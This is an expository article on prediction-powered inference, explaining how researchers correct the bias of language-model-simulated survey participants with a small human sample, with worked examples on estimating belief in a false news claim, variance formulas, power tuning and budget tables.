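# Combining simulated and human participants with prediction-powered inference

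## Why combine simulated participants with real ones?

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method that combines a small set of real measurements with a large set of cheap predictions. In research on human behaviour, the real measurements are people's answers to a survey or their reactions to a text. The predictions come from a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of writing to produce plausible text. Collecting human answers is slow and expensive because researchers have to recruit and pay people. A language model can predict the answers of a hundred thousand people for a small fraction of the cost, but its predictions contain errors of unknown size and direction. PPI uses the human answers to estimate those errors and correct for them.

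### How researchers make a simulated participant

A simulated participant is a language model that receives a person's profile and predicts that person's response. In the simplest version, the researcher writes a short prompt with an age, a sex, a level of education and perhaps a political party, adds the question or text that a real participant would see, and asks how such a person would respond. *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) described an early version that took details such as a name and an occupation, together with the experimental condition, and produced a record of the simulated experiment.

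A "digital twin" draws on much more information about one person, such as an interview transcript or their answers to earlier surveys. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large projects of this kind. Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people, built a twin of each, and had the twins answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The twins reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people did when they retook the survey two weeks later. People contradict their own earlier answers fairly often, so the twins' absolute accuracy is lower than 85%. Toubia and colleagues, working with 2,058 people, reached 88% on a similar measure for experiments in behavioural economics.

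Researchers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on records of what real participants did. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments for this purpose. Fine-tuning made the model's predictions more accurate, even for studies it had not been trained on.

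### A running case, and the terms it needs

Suppose a news site publishes an article containing a false claim, and a researcher wants to know what share of readers believe the claim after reading it. The estimand, the exact quantity the study aims to estimate, is the share of all adults in the country who would say the claim is true if they read the article and then answered a set question. Studying a different population, or asking the same question a week later, would change the estimand. Assume the true share is 30%, though the researcher does not know this.

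The researcher shows the article to 400 adults drawn at random. Another 400 would have given a slightly different figure. Variance measures how widely the estimates would scatter if the researcher repeated the study many times, and bias is the difference between the average of those estimates and the truth. An estimate from a random sample has no bias, but with only 400 people it has substantial variance. The researcher therefore reports a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. With 400 readers, it extends about 4.5 percentage points to either side of the estimate. Halving that width would take four times as many readers, which is why simulated readers are appealing.

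Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value. It can fall far below the stated 95%. Suppose the researcher replaces the 400 people with 400 simulated readers who are somewhat too credulous, so that on average 38% of them believe the claim. The interval, calculated in the ordinary way, is about as wide as before, but it contains the true 30% in only about one study in twelve. With 100,000 simulated readers, the interval runs from roughly 37.7% to 38.3% and practically never contains the true value. The extra data reduce the variance but not the bias, and the ordinary formula for the interval accounts only for variance.

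### How far simulated answers depart from human ones

Whether this matters depends on how large the biases are in practice. There is good evidence that language models can partly predict human responses. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. As the economist Bickley recounts, the predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, but they were about twice as large. A researcher could have used them to guess which of two messages would work better, but they would have been a poor guide to how well either would work.

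Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) found the same mixture when they reran 156 psychology and management experiments with three language models in place of people (*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*). Depending on the model, the simulated participants reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects (the average differences made by a single experimental change) and 46% to 63% of interactions (where the effect of one factor depends on another). But when the original study had found no significant effect in humans, the models produced a significant one in 68% to 83% of cases. That range is close to the one for main effects, so a significant result in simulation is weak evidence that people would show any effect.

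A milder explanation of the null findings, offered by Cui and colleagues, is that simulated data contain less noise, so a test can detect effects that a human study would miss. Some of the human nulls probably are missed effects, since many behavioural studies are small. But lower noise can't fully explain the results, because the simulated effects were also two to three times as large as the human ones. The low noise is itself a distortion, because real readers of the same age and party disagree with each other more than simulated ones do, and a significance test measures an effect relative to that disagreement. The models did worst on socially sensitive subjects such as race and gender, where, according to Hullman and colleagues, the rate of reproduced main effects dropped from 77% to 42%.

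Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones have the same problem. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 25 effects from eight experiments. They measured each effect by Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers. The three models missed the human value by 1.25 to 3.9 on average, which is a very large error. One possible cause is that simulated people answer too much alike, which reduces the spread and inflates d. Chiron, a model that Ye and colleagues fine-tuned to match the averages and spread of published human results, had an average error of only 0.224 and got the direction right in about 90% of comparisons.

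Fine-tuning helps a great deal, but it may not help enough. Hullman and colleagues put the effects that many social scientists look for at correlations of around 0.1 to 0.35, or d values of about 0.2 to 0.75. Chiron's typical error is as large as the effects at the lower end of that range.

Other work has looked at whole populations of simulated people. In *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared the output of 15 models with seven real surveys to see whether it reproduced patterns such as distributions, associations between variables and the order of events in people's lives. When the models had only a few facts about each person, they tended to reduce the variety of real people to a few types. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 models with the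 2024 General Social Survey and similarly found that a simulated person's opinions predict one another much better than a real person's do. In the running case, such a simulator would give too much weight to a reader's politics when predicting whether that reader believes the claim.

The gap can also change the conclusion of a study about a system that writes. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested two methods by which a program learns a user's preferred style from the user's edits to its summaries. After a single round of editing by GPT-4o, which played the users, both methods beat a program that learned nothing. With 30 real people, only one of the two methods improved from the first summary to the last, and Gröner and Chiou hesitated to call it better because the participants in that group seemed tired and mostly just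 deleted sentences. For an audience of children, summaries edited by GPT-4o averaged 157 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 88 for those edited by people. The human groups were small, with 8 to 13 people each, and GPT-4o is an old model by now. Still, a designer would want to know if users delete sentences because they are tired, and a simulated user may well not do this.

### Why high accuracy is not enough

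Better models may not solve the problem, because even a simulator that is right nine times out of ten can give misleading results when used on its own. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, tested this in a computer simulation where they knew the true answer. They took yes-or-no labels of the kind a language model might assign to documents, made 90% of them correct, and used them in a regression, an analysis that relates an outcome to explanatory variables. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. That figure comes from one artificial dataset and would differ for other data.

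The effect of a simulator's errors depends on their direction and on which readers they affect. If a simulator is wrong about 10% of readers and all the errors go the same way, the estimated share of believers is off by 10 points. If the errors cancel, the overall estimate is exactly right, but estimates for subgroups can still be wrong. Suppose that half of the readers get their news mainly from social media, and that 30% of each half believe the false claim. If the simulator predicts 34% for the social media users and 26% for the others, the overall share is still 30%, but the researcher would report an eight-point difference between the groups that does not exist.

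In general, let Z be the variable of interest, coded 1 for social media users and 0 for everyone else, and let ε be the simulator's error, the predicted response minus the real one. When researchers regress the simulated responses on Z, the bias in the estimated coefficient is

Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z),

the covariance of the error with the variable, divided by the variance of the variable. With two groups this is simply the average error in one minus the average error in the other. It is zero only if the errors are unrelated to Z, and the number of simulated readers appears nowhere in it.

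Z can just as well record which version of an article somebody read, the original or one with a correction attached. A simulator that overrates people's willingness to accept corrections then makes errors that depend on Z, and the estimated effect of the correction inherits them. The inflated effects in the replication studies are presumably errors of this kind. Surveys show the version with groups of people: Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, recall that simulated samples had come within four percentage points of the population's answers to common political questions, while concealing many errors for subgroups. (Their report comes from Verasight, a survey company, which has a commercial interest in human respondents.)

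### When simulated answers could stand in for human ones

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) sets out two conditions that must hold for a researcher to use a model's answers directly in an analysis.

The first is that there is no training leakage, meaning that the model was not trained on the material used to test it. If the model has read a published experiment and its results, its success in predicting those results is little evidence of how well it would do with a new article. The makers of the leading commercial models do not disclose their training data, so a researcher usually cannot rule leakage out. One solution is to use only texts written after the model's training ended. Another is to list all the scenarios of interest, draw some at random, and measure the model's accuracy on those. The result then holds for the whole list, even if the model has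 memorised part of it.

The second condition is much harder to satisfy. The model's errors must not change the averages the researcher uses to calculate the estimand. For a simple share, this means the errors must average out to zero, and for a regression they must also be unrelated to the explanatory variables. Ludwig and colleagues prove that knowing that a model is "pretty good" does not guarantee this. If the simulator's predicted share of believers is never more than 2 points off for any version of the article, it could still be 2 points too high for one version and 2 too low for the other. A true difference of 3 points would then appear as 7, or as 1 in the opposite direction. To be safe for every analysis that someone might run, a model has to reproduce the human measurement exactly.

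A researcher also cannot check the condition by looking at the simulated answers alone. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news, using nine wordings of the prompt for each model, and then estimated how the labels related to stock returns. Changing the model or the wording altered the size of the estimated relationship and sometimes its sign. The labels alone did not show which estimate to believe. Finding out requires human measurements for at least some of the cases, and the same measurements can be used to correct the estimate.

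### Three ways to use a simulator

Hullman and colleagues sort current uses of simulated participants into three strategies, which differ in when they use human data and for what purpose.

Under validate-then-simulate, the researcher first shows that a model reproduces known human results and then relies on it where no human results exist. In the running case, the researcher would check the simulator against past articles with known effects on readers and then trust it on the new one. The strategy needs both conditions above, but its users seldom test even the first. A review looked at 53 studies that compared language models with human participants, and only one of the 53 studies had tried the model on new scenarios.

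Simulate-then-validate reverses the order. The researcher might simulate reactions to fifty possible corrections of the article, pick the three most promising, and test those on people. Bias in the simulation does less damage here because the final evidence comes from people. But it can still lead the researcher to test the wrong candidates, especially when the real effects are small. In one set of experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, simulation gave the right sign for 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

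Statistical calibration, which includes PPI, uses both kinds of data in the final estimate. For example, the researcher asks 400 real readers (the human sample) and has the model predict their answers, along with those of a much larger set of profiles that have only predictions (the auxiliary file). The researcher then uses the gap between real and predicted answers in the human sample to correct for the model's bias. The model need not be accurate or unbiased, but the method imposes conditions on how the researcher draws the two sets of people. The model's accuracy affects only how much precision the researcher gains over using the 400 human answers alone. When a claim must be defensible, such as an estimate of the share of readers an article misleads, calibration is the only one of the three that uses the simulated answers as evidence and still gives an interval with known coverage.

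These methods matter for AI safety because AI systems write a growing share of what people read, and whether a text helps or harms depends on how people respond to it. Engineers can check a program that controls a valve against the physics of the valve, but nobody has an exact model of a reader. Even proposals for AI with mathematically guaranteed safety would therefore need some estimate of how people respond to what a system writes.

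## How does the correction work, and why can a biased simulator not bias the result?

In the running example, the researcher now has 400 real answers, and the model has made a prediction for each of those readers and for every profile in the auxiliary file. Each prediction is a probability, from 0 to 1, that the person believes the claim.

### The estimate, step by step

Write Y for a person's real response (1 if they believe the claim, 0 if they do not) and f for the model's prediction. The human sample has n = 400 people and the auxiliary file has N = 10,000 profiles. The basic estimator in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) takes three steps:

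1. Average the predictions in the auxiliary file. Suppose the result is 0.40.
2. For each person in the human sample, subtract the prediction from the real response, and average these differences. If 30% of the 400 people believe the claim and their predictions average 0.42, the result is 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12. This is the rectifier.
3. Add the two numbers: 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28.

In symbols,

estimate = (mean of f in the file) + (mean of Y − f in the human sample).

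To check for bias, take the expected value of each part, meaning its average over many repetitions of the study, and write E for it:

E[mean of f in the file] = E[f]

E[mean of Y − f in the human sample] = E[Y] − E[f]

E[estimate] = E[f] + E[Y] − E[f] = E[Y].

The model's average prediction enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves the average real response in the population, which is the estimand.

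The derivation holds even if f does not resemble Y. If the model's predictions were all 10 points higher, the first part would rise by 10 points and the rectifier would fall by 10, so the estimate would not change. If the model returned 0.7 for everybody, the estimate would be 0.7 + (0.30 − 0.7) = 0.30, the plain human average. The model's errors can also differ between groups without biasing the overall share, because the human sample contains the groups in the same proportions as the file, apart from chance. The derivation does require that both sets of people come from the same population and that the researcher finalizes the model before using the human answers.

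Reordering the terms makes it easier to see what the predictions do:

estimate = (mean of Y in the human sample) + (mean of f in the file − mean of f in the human sample).

PPI starts from the human average and adds an adjustment that is zero on average. Here the adjustment is 0.40 − 0.42 = −0.02, which lowers the estimate by two points. The model rates the profiles in the human sample as slightly more credulous than those in the file, which suggests that the sample happened to include a few too many believers.

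In this study, the adjustment makes the estimate worse. The true share is 30%, which the human average happened to match exactly, but PPI moved the estimate to 28%. The researcher has no way of knowing this. If the predictions are related to the answers at all, though, samples with unusually high predictions will tend to contain too many believers, so over many repetitions the adjustment will usually move the estimate in the right direction.

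### The variance and the interval

If the auxiliary file and the human sample are separate random draws, the variances of the two parts add up:

Var(estimate) = Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N.

The variance of the human average alone is Var(Y)/n. Because N is usually much larger than n, the term Var(f)/N is small, so PPI is more precise than the human average roughly when Var(Y − f) is smaller than Var(Y). PPI uses the human sample only to estimate the model's average error, which takes fewer people if the errors vary less from person to person than the responses do. Errors therefore reduce precision only when they differ unpredictably between people. A simulator that is 10 points too high for everyone works exactly as well for PPI as the same simulator without that error.

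The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of the estimate's variance, calculated from the data. This relies on the averages being close to normally distributed, which holds well with several hundred people and less well with 20. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give versions of the interval that do not need this approximation.

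For the running case, Var(Y) is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, so the human-only standard error is √(0.21/400) = 0.0229. Suppose the predictions have variance 0.09, and the correlation ρ between real and predicted responses is 0.4. The covariance is then 0.4 × √0.21 × √0.09 = 0.055, and

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(Y, f) = 0.21 + 0.09 − 0.11 = 0.19.

The standard error is √(0.19/400 + 0.09/10,000) = 0.0220, and the interval runs from 23.7% to 32.3%. This is as precise as a survey of about 434 people without a simulator, so the 10,400 predictions add about as much precision as 34 more respondents would.

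### Why full weight can be worse than none

The gain is small because the predictions add their own variance. Var(Y − f) increases with Var(f) and decreases with Cov(Y, f). *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) states that when the auxiliary file is much larger than the human sample, PPI is more precise than the human average only if Var(f) is less than 2 Cov(Y, f).

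This condition is easy to break. For example, if the researcher makes the model answer yes or no instead of giving a probability, and 40% of its answers are yes, Var(f) rises from 0.09 to 0.24. If the correlation stays at 0.4, the covariance is 0.09 and Var(Y − f) is 0.27, which is more than the human responses' own variance of 0.21. The standard error becomes 0.0265. The estimate is still unbiased and the interval still has the right coverage, but the estimate from 400 people is only as precise as one from 300 people without the model.

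The remedy is to multiply the adjustment by a weight λ:

estimate = (mean of Y in the human sample) + λ × (mean of f in the file − mean of f in the human sample).

With λ = 0 this is the human average, and with λ = 1 it is the original PPI estimator. The adjustment is zero on average whatever it is multiplied by, so any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. The variance is

[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, f) + λ² Var(f)]/n + λ² Var(f)/N.

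This is a parabola in λ. Setting its derivative to zero gives the lowest point,

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [Var(f) (1 + n/N)],

and putting that value back into the variance gives

(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ² N/(n + N)).

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) call this step power tuning in *PPI++*. In the running case, the weight is λ = 0.055/(0.09 × 1.04) = 0.59. The estimate is 0.30 − 0.59 × 0.02 = 0.288, with a standard error of 0.0211 and an interval from 24.7% to 33.0%. The effective sample size is 400/(1 − 0.16/1.04), or about 473 people. The yes-or-no simulator with the same correlation would get a weight of 0.36 and have the same standard error.

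The estimator's variance is a parabola in λ, symmetric about its lowest point, so λ = 1 gives a lower variance than λ = 0 exactly when the best λ is above one half. In the running example, the best λ is only slightly above one half.

Leaving aside the factor 1 + n/N, the weight λ is the slope of a regression of real responses on predicted ones. A slope of 0.61 means that when the model's predictions for two readers differ by 10 points, their real chances of believing the claim differ by about 6 points on average. Simulators that exaggerate differences between people get a weight below 1. If a model reliably predicted the opposite of what people answer, λ would be negative, which would reverse the predictions and make them useful.

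A simulation by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic shows how much tuning can matter. They drew real outcomes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and made predictions by adding random noise to those outcomes, using 10,000 predictions. When the noise was slight, tuned and untuned PPI did about equally well. When the noise had variance 1, tuned PPI clearly beat both untuned PPI and the human data alone. At that noise level, the prediction errors vary as much as the outcomes, so λ = 1 gains nothing. But the correlation between predictions and outcomes is still 0.71, so a λ of about one half nearly doubles the effective sample size.

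The claim in *PPI++* that its intervals always improve on those from human data alone is too strong for small samples, because the researcher has to estimate the best λ from the same few hundred people. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that, for normally distributed data and a very large auxiliary file, tuned PPI has a lower variance than the human average only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2).

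Tuning reduces the human-only variance by a share ρ², but the uncertainty in λ adds back a share (1 + ρ²)/(n − 1). The threshold is the correlation ρ at which these two shares are equal. With 400 people it is 0.05, which almost any useful simulator will exceed. With 20 people it is 0.24, so a simulator with a correlation of 0.2 would make the estimate slightly worse.

Mani and colleagues also show that using the same people to choose λ and to calculate the estimate introduces a small bias and can make the interval too narrow. To correct this, they split the human sample in half, choose λ on each half for use on the other, and average the two results. This raises the threshold somewhat, to 1/√(n/2 − 2). The difference hardly matters for studies with several hundred people, but it is important for a researcher who plans to use PPI because only 20 or 30 people are available.

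### How much a given correlation is worth

When the auxiliary file is very large, N/(n + N) is close to 1, and tuning multiplies the effective sample size by

1/(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation ρ | Gain 1/(1 − ρ²) | 400 people are worth, very large file | 400 people are worth, N = 10,000 | Interval narrower by (very large file) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 404 | 404 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 417 | 416 | 2% |
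| 0.3 | 1.10 | 440 | 438 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 1.19 | 476 | 473 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 533 | 527 | 13% |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 625 | 612 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 784 | 756 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 1,111 | 1,040 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 2,105 | 1,809 | 56% |

The effective sample size grows faster as the correlation rises. With a sample of 400 people, raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.4 adds about 60 to the effective sample size, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds more than 1,000. A perfect simulator would make the effective sample size n + N, or 10,400 in this example, because every profile would count as a real respondent.

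Adding more profiles to the auxiliary file soon helps very little. At a correlation of 0.4, going from 10,000 profiles to an unlimited number helps only as much as adding three human participants.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, express the same relation through R², the share of the variation in responses that the predictions explain. If the predictions are on the right scale, R² equals ρ². An R² of 0.10 then increases the effective number of respondents by 11%, 0.20 by 25% and 0.40 by 67%. They argue that a model too weak to forecast any one person's answer can still be worth using in a survey, because predictions are cheap and interviews are not.

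Because only the correlation matters, shifting and rescaling a simulator's predictions gives no gain in large samples beyond what tuning already delivers, as Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) prove in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*. If a researcher doubles every prediction, the tuned λ halves. A nonlinear correction can help, for instance when belief stays flat until the predicted probability reaches 0.6 and then climbs. Predictions that contain new information about who believes the claim would help more.

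### Medians and regression coefficients

The same idea works for quantities other than averages. Suppose the researcher asks readers to rate the claim's credibility from 0 to 100 and wants the median rating. A simple sum of predictions and errors doesn't give a median, but the researcher can test candidate values one at a time. If 40 is the median, half the population rates the claim 40 or less. PPI can estimate that share because it is an ordinary average.

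Suppose 45% of the predicted ratings in the file are at most 40. In the human sample, 55% of the real ratings and 48% of the predicted ratings are at most 40. The corrected share is 45 + (55 − 48) = 52%. If the margin of error is 4.5 points, 52% is compatible with 50%, so 40 stays in the confidence interval for the median. The researcher repeats this test for a fine grid of values and keeps every value that passes. Other quantiles work the same way, with a different target share in place of 50%.

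Both cases follow a general recipe. Many estimands are the value θ at which some function ψ of a person's data averages to zero over the population, a condition called an estimating equation. In the table, X stands for the explanatory variables, including a constant.

| Estimand | Function ψ that averages to zero |
|---|---|
| Mean | Y − θ |
| Quantile at level q | (1 if Y ≤ θ, otherwise 0) − q |
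| Linear regression coefficients | X (Y − X·θ) |
| Logistic regression coefficients | X (Y − 1/(1 + exp(−X·θ))) |

With only human data, the researcher finds the θ that makes the sample average of ψ equal to zero. With PPI, the researcher calculates ψ with predictions in place of responses as well, calls this ψ_f, and solves

(mean of ψ in the human sample) + λ × (mean of ψ_f in the file − mean of ψ_f in the human sample) = 0.

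The bracket has expectation zero for the same reason as before, so in large samples the corrected equation has the same solution as one with real responses for everybody. For most estimands, the original method searched a grid of candidate values, which becomes too large to search for a logistic regression with more than two or three coefficients. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic instead solved the equation directly and put a normal interval around the solution, which makes the method practical for ordinary regression models.

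The rectifier's role is clearest in linear regression. In the original algorithm, Angelopoulos and colleagues regress the predictions on X in the auxiliary file, regress the errors ε (predicted minus real) on X in the human sample, and subtract the second set of coefficients from the first. For a single explanatory variable Z, the coefficient of the second regression estimates Cov(Z, ε)/Var(Z), the bias from using the predictions alone. The earlier simulator predicted 34% for social media users and 26% for others, when the truth was 30% for both. The first regression gives a difference of 8 points and the second also gives 8 on average, so the corrected difference averages zero, which is the true difference.

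However, a simulator that predicts an outcome well may still not make the estimate of a coefficient more precise. Suppose instead that 50% of social media users and 10% of other people believe the claim, and that each group is half of the population. The simulator returns exactly 0.5 for every social media user and 0.1 for everyone else. These predictions have a correlation of 0.44 with the real responses, and with a large file they make the estimate of the overall share about as precise as 24% more human participants would. But they do not improve the precision of the estimated 40-point difference between the groups. Within each group, the mean prediction is the same in the file and the human sample, so the adjustment is zero and the estimated difference is the one from the human data alone.

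The estimate of this coefficient becomes more precise if the simulator can predict which social media users believe the claim. More generally, the predictions must be correlated with the part of the response that the explanatory variables leave unexplained. Simulators that work from a few demographic facts are likely to predict this part poorly, since the researcher's regression often includes the same facts. In two large American surveys, Wei and Zhu found smaller and less consistent gains for coefficients than for means. They advise researchers to judge a predictor by the precision it adds for the intended estimand, which seems right because its correlation with the outcome can be misleading.

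When a regression has several coefficients, PPI++ normally uses one λ for all of them and picks the value that minimises the sum of their variances. *Prediction De-Correlated Inference* (2023) points out that this sum can fall even when one coefficient's estimate becomes less precise than it would be with human data alone. A researcher who cares about one coefficient can tune λ for that one, and later methods use a separate weight for each part of the equation.

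### An estimator from the 1970s

Survey statisticians faced a similar problem long before language models. A statistical office might have the age, address and tax records of every household in a country but be able to interview only a few thousand. It could predict every household's answers from the records and use the interviews to correct the predictions. In 1976 Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published work on the difference estimator, which adds the average error in the sample to the average prediction for the whole population.

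*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the PPI estimator of a mean is identical to the difference estimator from survey sampling. PPI++ matches another survey-sampling method, the generalised regression estimator, which weights the predictions by the slope from regressing real responses on predicted ones. The formulas differ only in the factor 1 + n/N in λ. Survey statisticians usually have predictions for the entire population, so they know the mean prediction exactly. In PPI, the auxiliary file is itself a sample, and the factor accounts for the uncertainty this adds.

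Survey sampling and PPI also differ in what they treat as random. In survey sampling, the population is a fixed list of people with fixed answers, and only the choice of whom to interview is random. PPI treats everyone as a random draw from an unlimited population. The difference barely affects the results of a national survey. It matters more if the 10,000 profiles are the whole population of interest, such as all subscribers to a newsletter, and the 400 people are some of them. The tuned variance is then (1 − n/N) × Var(Y)(1 − ρ²)/n, and the standard error in the running case falls from 0.0211 to 0.0206. The estimand also changes to the share of these subscribers who would believe the claim, so the interval does not apply to future subscribers.

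The PPI adjustment is a control variate, a tool long used in computer simulation. To estimate an average more precisely, people who run simulations add a second quantity that has a known mean of zero and is correlated with the estimate's errors. Mani and colleagues note that Lavenberg and Welch worked out in 1981 how much precision is lost by estimating the weight from the same data, for normally distributed variables, and that this result implies the same threshold for the correlation.

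The corresponding method in missing-data statistics is augmented inverse-probability weighting, which Robins and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It treats everyone in the auxiliary file as having a missing answer. The statistician predicts an answer for each person and, where the real answer is available, adds the prediction error divided by the probability of observing that person's answer. For a mean, this is PPI with λ = 1/(1 + n/N), or 0.96 in the running case. This λ is best if the predictions equal the true average response of people with each profile, but it is too high if the simulator exaggerates.

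Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues proposed for documents labelled by language models, comes from this tradition. Each person or document gets a corrected outcome,

f + (R/π)(Y − f),

where R is 1 if a human response exists and 0 if not, and π is the probability with which the researcher selected that case for human measurement. The researcher then puts the corrected outcomes into an ordinary regression. Suppose the full file has 10,400 readers and the researcher asks 400 of them, chosen at random. Then π is 1/26. A reader with a prediction of 0.4 who turns out not to believe the claim gets a corrected outcome of 0.4 − 26 × 0.4 = −10, and a believer with the same prediction gets 16. Neither number means anything for the individual. Their average over the file, though, is the mean prediction plus the mean error, which is the PPI estimator with λ = 1 for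 a file that includes the human sample.

This form allows π to differ between cases, as long as the researcher knows it and it is never zero. A researcher could question older readers at twice the rate of younger ones and still get an unbiased estimate. However, dividing by small probabilities can make estimates unstable. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared the two methods on several text datasets. On a misinformation dataset, design-based supervised learning did worse at every sample size than both PPI and the expert labels alone. After ruling out several other explanations, the paper suggests that instability from weighting may be the reason, but does not establish this.

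### What the 2023 work added

Mozer argues that the estimators at the core of PPI are classical tools, and that the PPI literature has not fully acknowledged this. The second criticism is a little harsh, because Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote in their first paper that their estimator of a mean is the difference estimator, and *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) uses that name for the case λ = 1 throughout its discussion of tuning. But many later papers present the guarantee as new, and their readers miss a good deal by not knowing where it comes from.

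Survey statisticians routinely check whether prediction errors differ between subgroups and whether the sampled errors are typical of the population's. Mozer finds that PPI software lacks these checks. Survey statisticians also tend to calculate a separate correction for each group they want to compare. A researcher who uses one pooled correction for two groups gets a biased estimate of the difference between them, and Mozer shows that collecting more human answers doesn't remove the bias. This is a risk in experiments, where the groups are people who read different texts.

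Song and colleagues see PPI as new in the range of estimands it covers and the kind of prediction it uses. Survey sampling concentrated on means and totals, and used a handful of interpretable variables from official records. PPI covers regression coefficients, quantiles and anything else that minimises a convex loss function, and it accepts predictions from a system whose workings nobody understands. Mozer largely agrees, and also counts the explicit tuning of λ and convenient software as new.

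Still, PPI's novelty is easy to overstate. Missing-data theory had dealt with regression coefficients since the 1990s, and survey statisticians were using machine-learning predictions before 2023. A 2020 method for correcting analyses of predicted outcomes also started from a small labelled dataset, though unlike PPI it needed assumptions about how predictions relate to the truth. According to *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025), PPI++ falls short of the best precision that theory allows, and newer estimators come closer.

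The main contribution was probably to show researchers in many fields that one short procedure would work for their problems. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on problems from proteins to satellite images in the version they published in *Science*. Treating predictions as real data gave an interval that missed the true value every time. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, PPI needed 189 images classified by people, while the classical method needed 449. The predictor of how strongly yeast genes are expressed was weaker, and PPI reduced the number of measurements needed only from 900 to 764.

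Older methods need either variables that happen to be related to the outcome, such as those in official records, or past data on the same outcome to train a specialised predictor. For an article published this morning, there are no past data on who believes it. A language model can immediately predict whether a person believes the article from its text and the person's profile, and the classical correction then applies to that prediction as to any other.

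## How is an experiment with human and simulated participants designed?

Before collecting any answers, a researcher who plans to use PPI has to decide how many people to recruit, how many profiles to run through the model and what to put in the prompt. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) gives a method for making the first two decisions. A mixed-subjects design is a study that combines human and simulated responses from the start. The human participants are the gold standard, so the estimand is always a fact about people. The predictions are "potentially informative observations", and the researcher uses the human sample to measure how much they reveal about how people respond. If they reveal nothing, the weight λ is near zero.

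Broska and colleagues measure the value of the predictions by the PPI correlation. For an average, this is ρ, the correlation between real and predicted responses. For a regression coefficient, ppi_py, a software package that implements their method, calculates each person's contribution to the estimate from the real response and again from the predicted one, then correlates the two sets of contributions. A simulator can have a useful ρ and still not improve the estimate of a coefficient, as with the earlier one that gave every member of a group the same prediction.

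### Splitting a budget between people and predictions

A power analysis is a calculation, made before a study, of how large the study must be to detect an effect of a given size. In a mixed-subjects design it also has to divide the money between people and predictions. The variance of the tuned estimator can be rearranged as

Var(estimate) = Var(Y) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/(n + N)].

The simulator explains a share ρ² of the variation in responses, and PPI averages that part over everyone who has a prediction. It can average the rest only over the n people who answered. At the best split, one more dollar reduces the variance equally whether the researcher spends it on people or on predictions, which gives

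(n + N)/n = [ρ/√(1 − ρ²)] × √(cost of a person / cost of a prediction).

Suppose the budget is $5,000, a person costs $5 and a prediction costs $0.01. With ρ = 0.3, the best ratio is 0.314 × √500, or about 7 predictions per person. The budget pays for 986 people, a prediction for each of them, and predictions for another 5,950 profiles. The result is as precise as a survey of 1,069 people without a simulator. Without predictions, the same budget would pay for 1,000 people, so the predictions lower the standard error by about 3%.

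| Correlation ρ | People | Profiles in the auxiliary file | As precise as this many people alone | Standard error lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 996 | 1,240 | 1,001 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 991 | 3,530 | 1,023 | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 986 | 5,950 | 1,069 | 3.3% |
| 0.4 | 981 | 8,590 | 1,145 | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 975 | 11,610 | 1,267 | 11% |
| 0.7 | 958 | 20,040 | 1,800 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 915 | 41,350 | 4,411 | 52% |

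The number of people hardly changes from row to row. Even with a correlation of 0.9, more than 90% of the money in the best plan goes to human participants. A researcher satisfied with the precision of 1,000 people could save money instead, but at ρ = 0.3 the cost falls only from $5,000 to $4,679. Hullman and colleagues ask whether someone with enough human data to estimate the model's bias well would be just as happy using the human data alone. I think most researchers would be at correlations of 0.3 or below, but few would be at 0.7.

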